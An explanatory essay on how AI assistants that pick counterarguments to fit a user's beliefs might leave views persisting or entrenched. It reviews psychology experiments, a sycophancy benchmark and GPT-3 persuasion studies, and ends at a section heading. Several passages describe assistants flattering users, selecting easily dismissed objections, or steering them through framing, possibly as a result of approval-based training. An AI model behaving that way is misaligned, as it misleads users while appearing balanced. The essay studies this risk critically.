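# Personalized selection of counterarguments and the entrenchment of users' existing views

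## How an assistant can fit its objections to the user's beliefs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often give considerations for and against when they answer questions about ethics, politics and religion that people disagree on and no reference work settles. An *objection*, or counterargument, is a consideration that counts against a view the user holds or leans towards. A contested view usually faces more objections than fit in one answer, so the assistant leaves most of them out, and its choice may depend on who is asking. *Tailored selection* means choosing objections according to what the assistant knows or infers about the user's beliefs. *User-blind selection* means choosing them without access to the user's beliefs or identity.

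An assistant that tailors objections to a user may raise ones the user already knows how to dismiss. The user sees their view survive objections in an answer that looks balanced, and keeps it or holds it more firmly. Nobody appears to have run an experiment in which an assistant picked objections because a particular user could easily dismiss them, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from psychology experiments on opposing arguments, studies of persuasive chatbots, tests of what models leave out once they have information about the user, and mathematical models of belief.

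### Why readers rely on objections

Philosophical conclusions can't be tested the way code can be run or a forecast checked against events. Carlsmith observes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that ethics in particular never provides empirical feedback, since people can watch opinion change and see where a consensus forms, but this doesn't show whether the consensus is right. Proofs help only partly. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* explains that when a proof derives an unwelcome conclusion from plausible axioms, the reader must either reject an axiom or accept the conclusion, and the proof doesn't settle which.

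When an assistant argues for a philosophical conclusion, a reader can mostly just look at the objections and judge whether the replies hold up. This is a reasonable method. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that people recognize good philosophy more easily than they produce it. For example, it is easier to see that the philosopher Derek Parfit does very good work than to work at his level. If that is right, a reader can feel the force of an objection they would never have come up with, but only if they see it.

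Several proposals for safer AI build on this method, including debate, in which AIs argue over a question and humans decide who has the better case. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* lists debate among the ways AI could help people evaluate work that is hard to judge. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a similar system for the general public. It generates several personas that debate a controversial topic in front of the user, and it aims to show contrasting views whatever the user believed beforehand. The debates reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs) and loosened users' conviction in their initial beliefs more than a search system that displayed balanced snippets from opposing sides. That is evidence for showing people a broad range of views, but the experiment did not test what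 happens when a system picks opposing views based on which ones the user can already answer.

Selecting objections to fit the reader matters because what a reader can learn from an objection depends on how the assistant chose it. Carlsmith illustrates the general point with a police investigator who hears Bob's alibi. The investigator believes the story partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a reader whose view survives the hardest objections available has learned something about the view. But if the assistant chose objections this reader could answer, the view would have survived whether it was right or wrong, so the reader has learned almost nothing, even if the objections are worded identically in both cases.

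### A user who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion

A user might ask an assistant about population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who exists, how many people there are and how well they live. Suppose the user leans towards the *total view*. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of the online textbook utilitarianism.net, defines this as the view that the better of two outcomes is always the one with more total well-being. The total is the number of people multiplied by their average well-being, so a hundred people at level 10 count the same as two hundred at level 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives Parfit's formulation, in which the best outcome has "the greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living".

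Parfit also raised what *Population Ethics* calls the most prominent objection to the total view. If a larger population can make up for any loss in quality of life, then for any world full of people with excellent lives, there is a better world in which no one's life is more than barely worth living, provided enough people live there. This is called the *Repugnant Conclusion*.

Our user has told the assistant, in an earlier conversation, that they accept the Repugnant Conclusion. There is nothing eccentric about this. Tannsjo (2009), in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, defends the same position, and *Population Ethics* reports that a growing number of ethicists have come round to it. The chapter also sets out the replies such a user is likely to have at hand:

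- Human intuition copes badly with very large numbers, so it may miss how much a vast number of small goods adds up to.
- A life barely worth living is still worth living, and the person who has it has reason to be glad of it.
- Parfit's "mere addition paradox" reaches the same conclusion without assuming the total view. Start with a world of excellent lives and add people whose lives are good but slightly less so, harming no one. That does not seem worse. Now level everyone out, at an average a little above that of the enlarged world. That seems better. Repeat the two steps often enough and the result is an enormous population of lives barely worth living.

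The user now asks whether the total view is right and what the main problem with it is. The assistant argues for the view and offers the Repugnant Conclusion as its objection. It explains the objection accurately and adds that many philosophers find it decisive. The user remembers the replies to it and gives it no further thought.

Another objection was available. On the total view, happiness can outweigh suffering even when the two belong to different people, and even when the sufferers would not otherwise have existed. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a case called "Creating hell to please the blissful", in which everyone in a large population already has very high welfare. Creating new lives that are as bad as lives can be would raise each person's welfare still higher. On the total view, this is an improvement if the happy population is large enough.

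This would trouble our user. They have agreed that a great many modest lives can outweigh fewer splendid ones, but they have never agreed to create lives of torment in order to make happy people happier. Their usual replies also help less here. They can still appeal to large numbers, since the benefits to the happy are small and numerous. But their point about lives barely worth living doesn't apply, because the new lives are far worse than that, and neither does the mere addition argument, which begins by adding people whose lives are good.

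Real people do seem to divide at this point. *The Very Repugnant Conclusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, remarks that some people come to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, sometimes reluctantly, but find it harder to accept a version that adds a large population of sufferers. A few theorists also accept the Repugnant Conclusion, so a paradox that assumes it must be false won't persuade them. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore rebuilds the paradox on the weaker assumption that a theory should avoid the version with very bad lives in it. *The weight of suffering* (2022), a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, goes further and presents an argument from intuitively plausible principles to the conclusion that no amount of well-being can compensate for suffering beyond a certain depth.

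None of this refutes the total view. Our user might hear the torment objection, think about it for a week and keep their view, but they would then have better grounds for it. The assistant instead gave them a *dismissible objection*, one that this particular user can easily set aside, whatever its strength for other people. Every sentence in the answer was true, and a philosophy lecturer marking it would probably have approved of the choice of objection.

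### Number, strength and dismissibility

The lecturer would have missed the problem because an assistant can vary its objections from user to user in different ways, some much harder to see than others.

The most obvious difference is in the number of objections, which anyone can count by comparing two answers. An assistant might list five objections to the total view for a user who doubts it and two for a user who favours it.

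An objection's general strength is harder to judge, but judging it still does not require knowing the user. Suppose the assistant gave the doubter the Repugnant Conclusion and gave the supporter only the complaint that nobody can measure happiness precisely. That complaint applies to nearly every theory that gives weight to well-being, so it is a weak objection to the total view in particular. A panel of philosophers could identify it as the weaker of the two without knowing which user received it.

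Dismissibility can change while the other two stay fixed. A response might raise only one objection to the total view, the Repugnant Conclusion, which is the most famous in the field and gets full marks from the panel. This severely tests the view for a user who finds that conclusion intolerable, but not at all for our user, who accepts it. An evaluator can detect this difference only by knowing what the user already accepts. Familiarity is a rough guide, since someone who has met an objection many times has had time to find an answer to it, but users can still be troubled by a familiar objection or easily dismiss a new one. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations between AI and people with conspiracy beliefs, separates participants' comments that the AI raised perspectives or data they had not considered from comments that it repeated well-known arguments.

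An assistant may give a user an objection they can easily dismiss without having tailored it to them. If it led with the Repugnant Conclusion for every user, the user in our example would be untroubled only by bad luck, and many others would be troubled. Harmful tailoring systematically gives each user an objection they can easily dismiss.

### Persistence and entrenchment

Two outcomes are possible for the user in the example, and they need different evidence. *Persistence* means that the user's view stays the same because the assistant did not show the objections that would have changed it. *Entrenchment* means that the user ends up more confident in the view, or harder to persuade, than if the assistant had shown no objections.

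The user's view persists if they finish the conversation as sure of the total view as they began, when the torment case would have made them less sure. This requires nothing unusual in the user's psychology, since an objection they never hear can't change their mind. The view becomes entrenched only if the user also draws a conclusion from the conversation, such as "That was the best case against my view, and I had an answer to it." That conclusion is sensible if the assistant picked the objection for its force, but not if it picked the objection because this user could answer it, and the user usually can't tell which happened. A user who suspected the tailoring could discount the whole exercise, in which case their view would persist without becoming entrenched.

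A study therefore shows persistence in this sense only if it shows both that counterarguments left people unmoved and that other objections would have moved them.

### How the assistant comes to know, and what it does with the knowledge

*Personalization* means adapting an answer to information about the user. Most of it is harmless or useful, as when an assistant explains a tax rule differently to an accountant and to a student. An assistant can learn a user's views in several ways. The user may state an opinion outright or give identity cues, such as mentioning their church, party or profession, from which the assistant guesses their other views. The assistant may also have a memory of earlier conversations. Memory is probably the hardest of these for a user to notice, because a remark made in March can shape an answer in October, after the user has forgotten making it.

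Personalization can become *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's stated or inferred views. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured one form of it in 18 models. They wrote about 32 prompts for each of 349 propositions. Some prompts hinted that the user believed the proposition and others that the user doubted it, while avoiding new evidence either way. Other models then estimated how much belief in the proposition each prompt and each reply expressed. The score is the slope of the reply's belief on the user's, with both in log-odds, multiplied by 100. If a model scores 20, the belief expressed in its replies shifts on average about a fifth as far as the user's does. In August 2026, scores for the current flagship models ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Every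 model scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted.

Those numbers provide little evidence for or against tailored selection, because the score measures how much support a reply expresses for a claim. Two replies can express the same lukewarm support for the total view while one cites the Repugnant Conclusion and the other cites the lives of torment. A model could therefore score zero and still give each user the objection they find easiest to answer.

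An assistant could also fit its objections to the user's beliefs without intending to steer the user. Developers train assistants partly on human approval. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when AI writes research, optimizing for approval concentrates its errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the AI has no hidden agenda. The same logic plausibly applies to conversation. An objection the user can answer makes the reply seem fair and leaves the user feeling competent, while one that unsettles them may earn a lower rating. Training on those ratings would favour objections the user can answer, though no experiment has yet shown this. The assistant may also bring up the Repugnant Conclusion simply because its memory of this user contains a conversation about it and the topic looks relevant.

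More capable systems may be able to predict quite accurately what effect their choice will have. Carlsmith imagines an AI that can predict that a person will reach one answer if it presents a question one way and a different answer if it presents it another way. Asking the person which presentation they prefer does not solve the problem, because the AI also has to choose how to present that question.

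An assistant can also use its knowledge of a user's beliefs to find the objection they most need to hear, rather than one they can easily dismiss. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory and a chatbot answered those particular reasons with counterevidence. Their belief fell, but the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade without counterevidence. An assistant that doesn't know the user's beliefs cannot tailor its objections this way. One that remembers our user's position could note in a sentence that they have already accepted the Repugnant Conclusion, and spend the rest of the answer on the lives of torment.

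## Experiments on hearing and dismissing opposing arguments

Training on user approval would teach an assistant to raise easily dismissed objections only if users react well to them. Psychologists began testing something close to this in the 1960s by letting people decide how much of an opposing message to hear. Later experimenters removed that choice and recorded how people responded to an opposing argument. In both kinds of study, the experimenters wrote or picked the arguments in advance without fitting them to individuals, so they did not test personalized selection. They did test two assumptions behind the worry about it: that people prefer to hear objections they can answer, and that such objections leave their views unchanged or strengthen them.

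### Which messages people chose to hear

The most direct test of the first assumption is an experiment that the psychologists Kleinhesselink and Edwards published in 1975. Soley (1981), in *A Set Theory Investigation of the Selective Exposure Hypothesis*, describes it in a review of research on selective exposure, the tendency to choose information that agrees with one's views. Kleinhesselink and Edwards surveyed an introductory psychology class and picked 60 students who strongly supported or opposed legalizing marijuana. Each student heard a taped speech on legalization and a neutral tape about imprinting in young animals. Static covered the recording, and the student could clear it by pressing a button.

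Fifteen students heard each of four versions of the speech. The speech either supported or opposed the student's position, and its arguments were either hard or easy to refute. Kleinhesselink and Edwards counted how often each student pressed the button.

They borrowed this technique from Brock and Balloun, who had used it in 1967 with messages about smoking and religion. It measures willingness to listen because the tape plays regardless, but students can hear it well only if they keep making a small effort. Asking people what they would like to hear works less well. As Soley notes, people who rank article titles by interest may not believe they will have to read the articles. They may also want to look fair-minded. In *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (2009), a meta-analysis of selective exposure studies, Hart, Albarracín and colleagues found a weaker preference for information that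 agreed with people's views when those views were not anonymous.

Of the four speeches, students pressed the button most to hear the one that supported their side with arguments that were hard to refute and the one that opposed it with arguments that were easy to refute. This interaction between side and refutability was statistically significant. Students averaged 10.08 presses for supportive speeches and 8.76 for opposing ones, a difference that was not significant. So these students were fairly willing to listen to the other side when its arguments were weak.

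The experiment had fifteen students per group and covered a single topic, so its result needs support from other studies. Soley objects that refutability can guide people's choices only if they know how refutable a message is, which usually means they have heard part of it or know something about its source. This limits how well the experiment applies to choosing a newspaper. It matters less for a chatbot's answer, since users have read the counterargument by the time they rate the reply.

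A bigger problem is that Kleinhesselink and Edwards varied the arguments' general strength, making the easy speeches easy for listeners in general to refute. An objection can be strong in general but easy for a particular user to dismiss, as the Repugnant Conclusion is for someone who accepts it. Listeners probably respond to their own sense that they can answer an argument, whatever gives them that sense, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the argument's general strength.

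### Weak opponents in earlier and later studies

Lowin proposed in 1967 that refuting an opposing argument protects a belief as well as avoiding the argument does, so someone who wants to keep a belief would have no reason to avoid weak objections and some reason to seek them out. He tested this by mail on people whose leanings in the 1964 US presidential race he had already measured. He sent them a list of campaign literature that included strong and weak material for each side, with a covering letter from an invented public interest organization and a postcard for ordering items. Soley reports that ease of refutation significantly affected what people ordered, and that they preferred material on their own side overall.

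In another experiment in 1969, Lowin attributed the material to experts or novices. The meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues reports the results as *d*, a difference measured in standard deviations, with positive values meaning that people preferred information that agreed with them. With high-quality material, participants preferred their own side, at 0.52 for those confident in their view and 0.64 for the less confident. With low-quality material, they preferred the opposing side, at −0.50 for the confident and −0.18 for the less confident.

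Across 300 samples and conditions, Hart and colleagues found an average preference for agreeable information of 0.36, which fell to 0.01 where the opposing information was of low quality. The drop is consistent with Lowin's view, but in nearly all of these studies the quality of the two sides rose and fell together (the correlation was 0.96). People may therefore have lost interest in their own side because it was badly argued, not because they liked weak opposing arguments.

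Two experiments that Frey published in 1981 come closer to separating these explanations, because he varied the quality of each side independently. When both sides were good, the preference for agreeable information was 0.50 in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second. When only the opposing side was weak, the preference fell to 0.23 in the first, as Lowin would predict, but rose slightly to 0.69 in the second. When only the supportive side was weak, the preference disappeared in both. When Hart and colleagues restricted the comparison to studies that varied the quality of opposing information, the average preference was 0.38 for high quality and 0.13 for low. That difference was significant under one of their two statistical models but not under the other, which allows the true effect to differ between studies.

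There is better evidence that people want strong arguments for their own view than that they want weak arguments against it. The preference for weak opposing arguments has appeared in several experiments with different methods, but it is not reliable enough to assume for every user and topic.

### What people do with arguments they can't avoid

Users normally read the objections an assistant raises, so it matters how people respond to opposing arguments they have read. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed that reading an argument automatically brings some related beliefs to mind. In their account, readers accept the argument more or less at face value if it fits what they already believe, but otherwise deliberately search memory for something to undermine it. What they find then lowers their estimate of the argument's strength. Edwards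 and Smith called this habit of scrutinizing arguments against one's view harder than arguments for it *disconfirmation bias*.

The researchers surveyed 112 University of Michigan undergraduates about a range of issues, and 54 of them completed an experiment four to six weeks later. The experiment covered seven issues, including the death penalty, parental consent for abortion, and adoption by gay and lesbian couples. For each issue, the students read one argument per side, 14 in all, each with one premise and a conclusion. On the death penalty, they read that it should be abolished because executions risk killing innocent people, and that it should be kept because an executed person will never commit another crime.

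The students rated each argument from 1 to 7. They were instructed to judge how well the conclusion followed from the premise, regardless of whether they agreed with it. A computer recorded their reading times. Afterwards they had three minutes per issue to list whatever thoughts came to mind about one of the conclusions.

On five of the seven issues, students with firm views rated arguments against their position about half as strong as arguments for it. They also spent longer reading the opposing arguments on those five issues, and students who disagreed with a conclusion listed more refutations of it than students who agreed. On three issues, students listed significantly more thoughts in total when they disagreed with the conclusion. The two exceptions to the overall pattern were the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol, which were among the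 issues students knew least about.

A simpler explanation is that people read opposing arguments more slowly because they are less familiar with them. Edwards and Smith reply that students who read for longer also produced more thoughts, which suggests that they used the extra time to think about the arguments.

A second experiment, with 85 Brown University undergraduates, used only the argument about executing the innocent. Edwards and Smith chose students who had scored in the middle range on a test of facts about the death penalty, so that differences in knowledge could not explain the results. Students who disagreed with the argument's conclusion listed an average of 5.21 thoughts, compared with 3.45 for those who agreed. Among those who disagreed, students with strong feelings about the death penalty rated the argument lower and produced more refutations.

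Many of these refutations repeated the same point in different words, even though the instructions asked for distinct thoughts. In the first experiment, one student defended adoption by gay couples by writing that they can provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then that they can provide as much monitoring and financial support. Edwards and Smith suspect that people treat the number of refutations as a sign of how well they have answered an argument. If so, a user could feel they had answered an objection thoroughly after rewording one reply several times.

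This account suggests that some objections are easy for a particular person to dismiss because they already have a reply in memory and find it almost at once. However, Edwards and Smith measured how strong the arguments seemed and what people thought about them. They did not report whether anyone's belief about the issue changed.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) examined how people evaluate arguments about affirmative action and gun control, in two studies of 126 and 136 students. They took the arguments from real political groups because they thought earlier materials had been too bland to provoke much bias. They also measured attitudes with six questions, whereas earlier researchers had often used one.

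Each student did two tasks, each on a different issue. In the first task, a screen showed 16 hidden arguments labelled by source, such as the Republican Party or the National Rifle Association, and the student could open eight. In the second task, the student rated the strength of four arguments on each side from 0 to 100. In the second study, students also listed their thoughts about four of the arguments. Taber and Lodge repeatedly asked students to be even-handed and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

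Students nonetheless tended to open arguments from their own side when they could choose, rated those arguments as stronger, and spent their effort on refuting the others. After both tasks, their attitudes became more extreme, especially among students who felt strongly or knew a lot about politics. Taber and Lodge explain this as *motivated reasoning*, reasoning shaped by the wish to reach or keep a particular conclusion. In their view, people try to be fair and aren't lying to themselves, but their feelings about a topic arise before deliberate thought and steer it. Knowledgeable people are more prone to the bias because they have more material for counterarguments.

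### Whether opposing arguments backfire

Taber and Lodge's own account of the literature gives some reason for caution about concluding from this that showing people the other side makes them more extreme. The best-known evidence for polarization was a 1979 study of the death penalty by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who asked participants whether they felt their views had become more extreme. Taber and Lodge point out that researchers who measured attitudes directly, before and after, had repeatedly failed to reproduce the result.

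Another problem is that everyone in the 1979 study and in Taber and Lodge's rating task read arguments for both sides. If a supporter of gun control reads four arguments for it and four against and ends up more in favour, the four supportive arguments may have caused the whole change. To find out whether opposing arguments strengthen people's existing views, an experimenter has to vary who receives them.

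*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, reports three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. They randomly assigned people to receive different information, then compared how those with different starting views responded. On average, people moved towards the information they received, even when it went against their existing position. Guess and Coppock found no sign of the backlash that earlier work had led many to expect.

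In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that the weapons had existed. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for this backfire effect across 52 issues, with more than 10,000 participants, and reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) that no correction produced it. Some conspiracy believers likewise lost confidence in their beliefs after a chatbot answered their reasons for holding them. Corrections may still backfire for some people in some circumstances, but that isn't the usual response.

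This is all consistent with Edwards and Smith, because people can scrutinize opposing arguments harder and still update on them. Suppose someone is 80% confident in a view, which is odds of 4 to 1. They read an objection that, taken at face value, they would be twice as likely to encounter if the view were false. Accepting it would halve their odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. Instead they look for flaws, find a few, and decide the objection is only 1.25 times as likely if the view is false. Their odds fall to 3.2 to 1, or 76%, so they still move towards the objection, but much less than if they had accepted it at face value.

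Now suppose the same person also reads an equally good argument for their view and accepts it at face value, which doubles their odds. Together, the two arguments raise their odds from 4 to 1 (80%) to 6.4 to 1 (about 86%). The balanced pair has made them more confident, even though the objection alone lowered their confidence. Taber and Lodge's students could have become more extreme in the same way, without any opposing argument backfiring.

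An assistant's answer that argues for a user's view and then raises an objection has much the same structure. In this example, the user ends up more confident than they started, but this isn't entrenchment, because their confidence would have reached 89% without the objection. Entrenchment requires the objection itself to increase confidence.

Edwards and Smith argue that unequal scrutiny can be sensible, because looking for a flaw takes effort and is more likely to turn one up when the conclusion seems improbable. A scientist whose experiment contradicts a well-established principle would not be called biased for checking the equipment. This defence doesn't justify counting one refutation three times, and it depends on the scientist having good grounds for the principle. Edwards and Smith doubt that people always form their views on subjects like abortion so carefully.

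Researchers still disagree about whether thinking harder makes people less biased. Hutmacher, Altenmüller and Winter (2025), in *Cure or curse?*, review studies in which more thoughtful or knowledgeable people were less biased, studies in which they were more biased, and many that found no clear difference. The last group includes a preregistered replication of work on "motivated numeracy", the claim that people who are good with numbers use the skill to explain away unwelcome data. These mixed results weaken the case for treating Taber and Lodge's finding about politically knowledgeable people as a general rule.

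Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that the effect of extra thought depends on the person's goal. Someone who mainly wants the right answer would use it to correct their first reaction, while someone who mainly wants to defend a conclusion would use it to build a better defence. This would reconcile the findings, but they know of no experiment that properly varied or measured both the goal and the amount of thought and tested how the two interact.

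Opposing arguments usually move people a little toward the other side, even people who resist them. The most serious risk therefore seems to be that an assistant leaves out the objection that would have moved a user. Leaving out the best objections would do little harm if they usually drove people further into their views. These findings make it plausible that selective omission helps existing views persist, but suggest that entrenchment, where those views grow stronger, needs a separate explanation.

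### When a failed objection adds confidence

One possible explanation comes from research on making beliefs resistant to attack. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, reports that arguments for a belief do little to protect it against later persuasion if they don't mention counterarguments. Mentioning some counterarguments and refuting them protected beliefs better, and McGuire compared this to vaccinating someone with a weakened virus. If this works the same way in conversation, an assistant that raises one objection the user can answer may leave their view harder to change than an assistant that raises none.

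The comparison is imperfect because McGuire used truisms, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, that his participants had probably never heard disputed. A person with a settled position in population ethics has already met objections and may gain little further resistance.

In *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* (2002), Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty studied what people conclude from their own resistance to persuasion. They had students argue against a message in favour of compulsory final exams at their university. All the students received the same arguments, but Tormala and Petty led some to think the arguments were strong and others to think they were weak. Students who resisted the message became more certain of their original attitude, but only if they believed the message was strong. In further experiments, students who had resisted a supposedly strong message were also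 harder to persuade the next time.

People thus became more certain only if they successfully resisted an argument and thought it was a strong one. A user can resist an objection that is weak by anyone's standards, but probably won't think it was strong. A famous and respected objection that the user can already answer meets both conditions. For example, an assistant that says many philosophers find the Repugnant Conclusion decisive is telling the truth, but it also gives a user who accepts that conclusion a reason to be impressed by their own reply. Tormala and Petty didn't test objections chosen in this way, but their result suggests that well-regarded objections that a user can dismiss are the most likely to entrench the user's view.

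### What user approval would reward

Kleinhesselink and Edwards found that listeners made the most effort to hear strong arguments for their own side and weak arguments against it. If training on ratings does favour objections that users can answer, the highest-rated answers might combine the two. Such answers could pass for balanced because they would contain something from each side. An assistant that left out objections altogether might be rated lower, since its answers would lack the appeal of objections that are easy to refute.

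Pressing a button to hear a tape differs from rating a chatbot's reply. A user might listen eagerly to a weak objection and then give the answer a lower rating for being shallow. Well-regarded objections that the user can dismiss would partly avoid this problem, because they don't look shallow.

People's preference for agreeable information also depends on what they want from the conversation. In the studies Hart and colleagues collected, the preference reversed, to −0.39, when opposing information was more useful for the task at hand, such as preparing for a debate. A student about to defend a thesis on the total view would probably welcome the torment objection and rate the answer highly. The preference was stronger on issues tied to people's values (0.51, against 0.24 on other issues) and among people with low confidence in their position (0.45, against 0.23 among the highly confident).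 User approval would therefore favour comfortable answers most among people who are unsure about a moral question and have no practical reason to hear the other side. A good objection might well have changed these people's minds.

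## Counterarguments written against one person's own convictions

In the large studies that found no backfire, the researchers chose the issues. Many participants may have had no strong feelings about the minimum wage or capital punishment, and perhaps people harden their views only when someone challenges one they care about. Language models make this easier to test because they can generate, within seconds, an argument against a view that each participant says matters to them.

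Velez and Liu (2024) report five experiments of this kind in *Confronting Core Issues*. Velez had trained at Stony Brook, where Taber and Lodge did their work on motivated reasoning. In *The Fairest Test*, his account of the project, he recalls imagining that Taber and Lodge might answer the newer findings by saying that the beliefs weren't worth defending, the issues were too distant, or the information wasn't emotionally charged enough. He wanted to give their theory its most generous test.

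### How the experiments worked

Each participant named a political issue they cared deeply about and wrote a sentence giving their position. GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, condensed this into a one-sentence statement and then wrote arguments about it. The answers covered 66 topics. Abortion and health care came up often, but no issue made up more than a quarter of the responses.

The experiments used four main measures. *Strength* is how strongly participants agreed with their own statement, on a scale from 1 to 7, and *certainty* is how sure they were of it. *Defence* is how willing they were to stand up for it in settings such as a live interview or a campus speech. *Extremity* is what they would sacrifice for it, such as a friendship or their freedom.

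| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Comparison group read | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (2022) | 1,782 | Four short opposing arguments, or two for each side | Four short supportive arguments | No change in strength; certainty lower in one of four comparisons |
| 2 (2022) | 1,137 | The same, a week after a first survey | The same | No change in strength; certainty slightly lower |
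| 3 (2022) | 2,000 recruited | A civil opposing paragraph | An unrelated text | Strength down 0.51 points; no change in certainty |
| 4 (2023) | 2,017 | A hostile opposing paragraph | An unrelated text | Defence up 0.19 points, extremity up 0.18 |
| 5 (2023) | 1,922 | A civil or a hostile opposing paragraph | An unrelated text | Civil: defence down 0.22 points. Hostile: extremity up 0.20 |

### Civil arguments weakened core convictions

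In the first two experiments, participants typed their thoughts under each argument. Velez and Liu told half of them to ignore their feelings and judge whether each argument was true, and the other half to consider how it fitted their existing beliefs without worrying about accuracy. Although the second instruction encouraged people to defend themselves, those who received it showed no sign of becoming more entrenched in their views. In the first experiment, participants who received this instruction and a mixture of arguments ended up 0.88 points less certain, on a 100-point scale, than those who read only supportive arguments.

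That comparison can mislead because, if supportive arguments raise people's confidence, a group that read opposing ones will look less confident beside them even if its own confidence hasn't changed. In the second experiment, Velez and Liu compared people's answers with those they had given a week earlier. People who read opposing or mixed arguments had become less certain, while those who read supportive arguments had mostly stayed the same or become slightly less certain.

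The convictions seem to have been real. In the second experiment, 76% of participants said they had held their position for more than four years, and 81% gave it the same strength rating in both surveys. For comparison, participants also picked an issue they followed without having a strong opinion. Only 41% had held their view on that issue for more than four years, and 44% gave it the same rating twice.

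Such firm convictions are hard to study because they start near the top of the scale. Average certainty in the first experiment was 97 out of 100 before anyone had read an argument, and a participant who starts at 100 can't report becoming more certain. Softening would therefore be much easier to detect than hardening, so the lack of polarization in the first two experiments is, by itself, weak evidence that the arguments didn't harden participants' views.

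The third experiment gave clearer results. GPT-3 wrote a "paragraph-long passionate rebuttal" in the voice of someone who strongly disagreed with the participant, while the comparison group read a news-like text on an unrelated subject. The rebuttal lowered attitude strength by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which Velez and Liu note is comparable to effects in other persuasion research. The drop was somewhat larger among people who knew more about politics, though this difference only just reached statistical significance. Taber and Lodge, by contrast, had found that knowledgeable students were especially likely to become more extreme.

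People can lose some conviction even about the issue they care about most after reading one civil paragraph against their view, so leaving out counterarguments seems harmful even when views are firmly held.

### Participants dismissed arguments without hardening

Participants scrutinized opposing arguments more closely. In the first experiment, they wrote dismissive comments on about 9% of the arguments when all four supported their view and about 25% when all four opposed it. They also spent slightly longer on the opposing arguments. In the second experiment, opposing arguments raised the share of dismissive comments by 12 percentage points on the issue participants cared about most and by 5 points on the issue they cared less about. On a seven-point scale, participants rated supporting arguments 2.7 points stronger than opposing ones on the issue they cared about most, and about half a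 point stronger on the other.

Velez and Liu observed the disconfirmation bias that Edwards and Smith described, and it was stronger in people with stronger convictions, as the theory predicts. According to Taber and Lodge, this bias should also lead to polarization, because each time people refute a counterargument, they have more support for their original view in memory. Velez and Liu found that people refuted the counterarguments but did not become more polarized.

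Their result also bears on weak objections, since some of GPT-3's arguments were easy to dismiss. When one participant wrote that Congress should address the cost of health care, for example, GPT-3 produced the objection that some solutions might be unpopular with voters. Velez and Liu note that in earlier studies weak opposing arguments provoked more refuting thoughts than strong ones. If refuting an argument were enough to harden people's views, weak arguments should have been especially likely to harden them.

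Dismissing an objection therefore doesn't seem to be enough to entrench a view. Tormala and Petty's work suggested that people gain confidence from resisting an argument they believe to be strong, and that explanation is still possible. Velez and Liu's participants mostly thought the opposing arguments on their core issue were weak, and nobody told them that experts found the arguments decisive, so they had little reason to gain confidence from resisting them.

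### Why hostile arguments had a different effect

In the fourth experiment, Velez and Liu told GPT-3 to write an emotionally charged counterargument that directly attacked what each participant had said. Someone who wanted public universities to be free read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. Velez and Liu also switched to the defence and extremity scales, on which far fewer people start at the maximum. People who read the attack were more willing to defend their position and make sacrifices for it than people who read an unrelated text.

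The tone and the scales had changed together, so either could have explained the new result. The fifth experiment separated them by using the new scales for both a civil and a hostile argument. One participant wanted to spend less on war and more on fighting pollution. The civil argument was that the government has a duty to protect its citizens and should find a balance. The hostile argument was a similar one about national security, but it included the claims that the suggestion was reckless and that the participant was endangering the country for a "misguided environmental agenda".

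Velez and Liu conclude that only the hostile arguments polarized people, but their results support a slightly weaker claim. The hostile argument raised extremity by 0.20 points, as in the fourth experiment, and the civil argument raised it by 0.09 points, which was not significant. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.07, so chance could easily account for the difference between them. The tones differed more clearly in their effect on people's willingness to defend their position. Civil arguments reduced it, while hostile arguments had no effect, unlike in the fourth experiment.

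To explain the pattern, Velez and Liu suggest that people reply in the style others use with them. On this account, a reader who feels attacked argues back and becomes more entrenched, while one who feels respected is more willing to concede something. The experiments didn't measure this process, but it would explain why the civil arguments drew plenty of refutation without polarizing readers. It also fits other evidence that backlash is unusual. When people read arguments written by ordinary members of the public, the backlash rate was around 11%, which Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025) describes as indistinguishable from measurement error.

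The hostile arguments may not have caused entrenchment. Someone who has just read an insult may be more willing to lose a friend over an issue without being more certain that they're right. Velez and Liu didn't follow the attack with a good argument to see whether people had become harder to persuade.

Commercial assistants rarely insult their users, so hostility is probably not the main way they would harden anyone's views. They could still expose users to hostility by quoting the angriest opponents of a user's view when presenting the case against it. The user would then see the other side, but in a form unlikely to persuade them. No one seems to have tested this.

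### Better conversations with the same opinions

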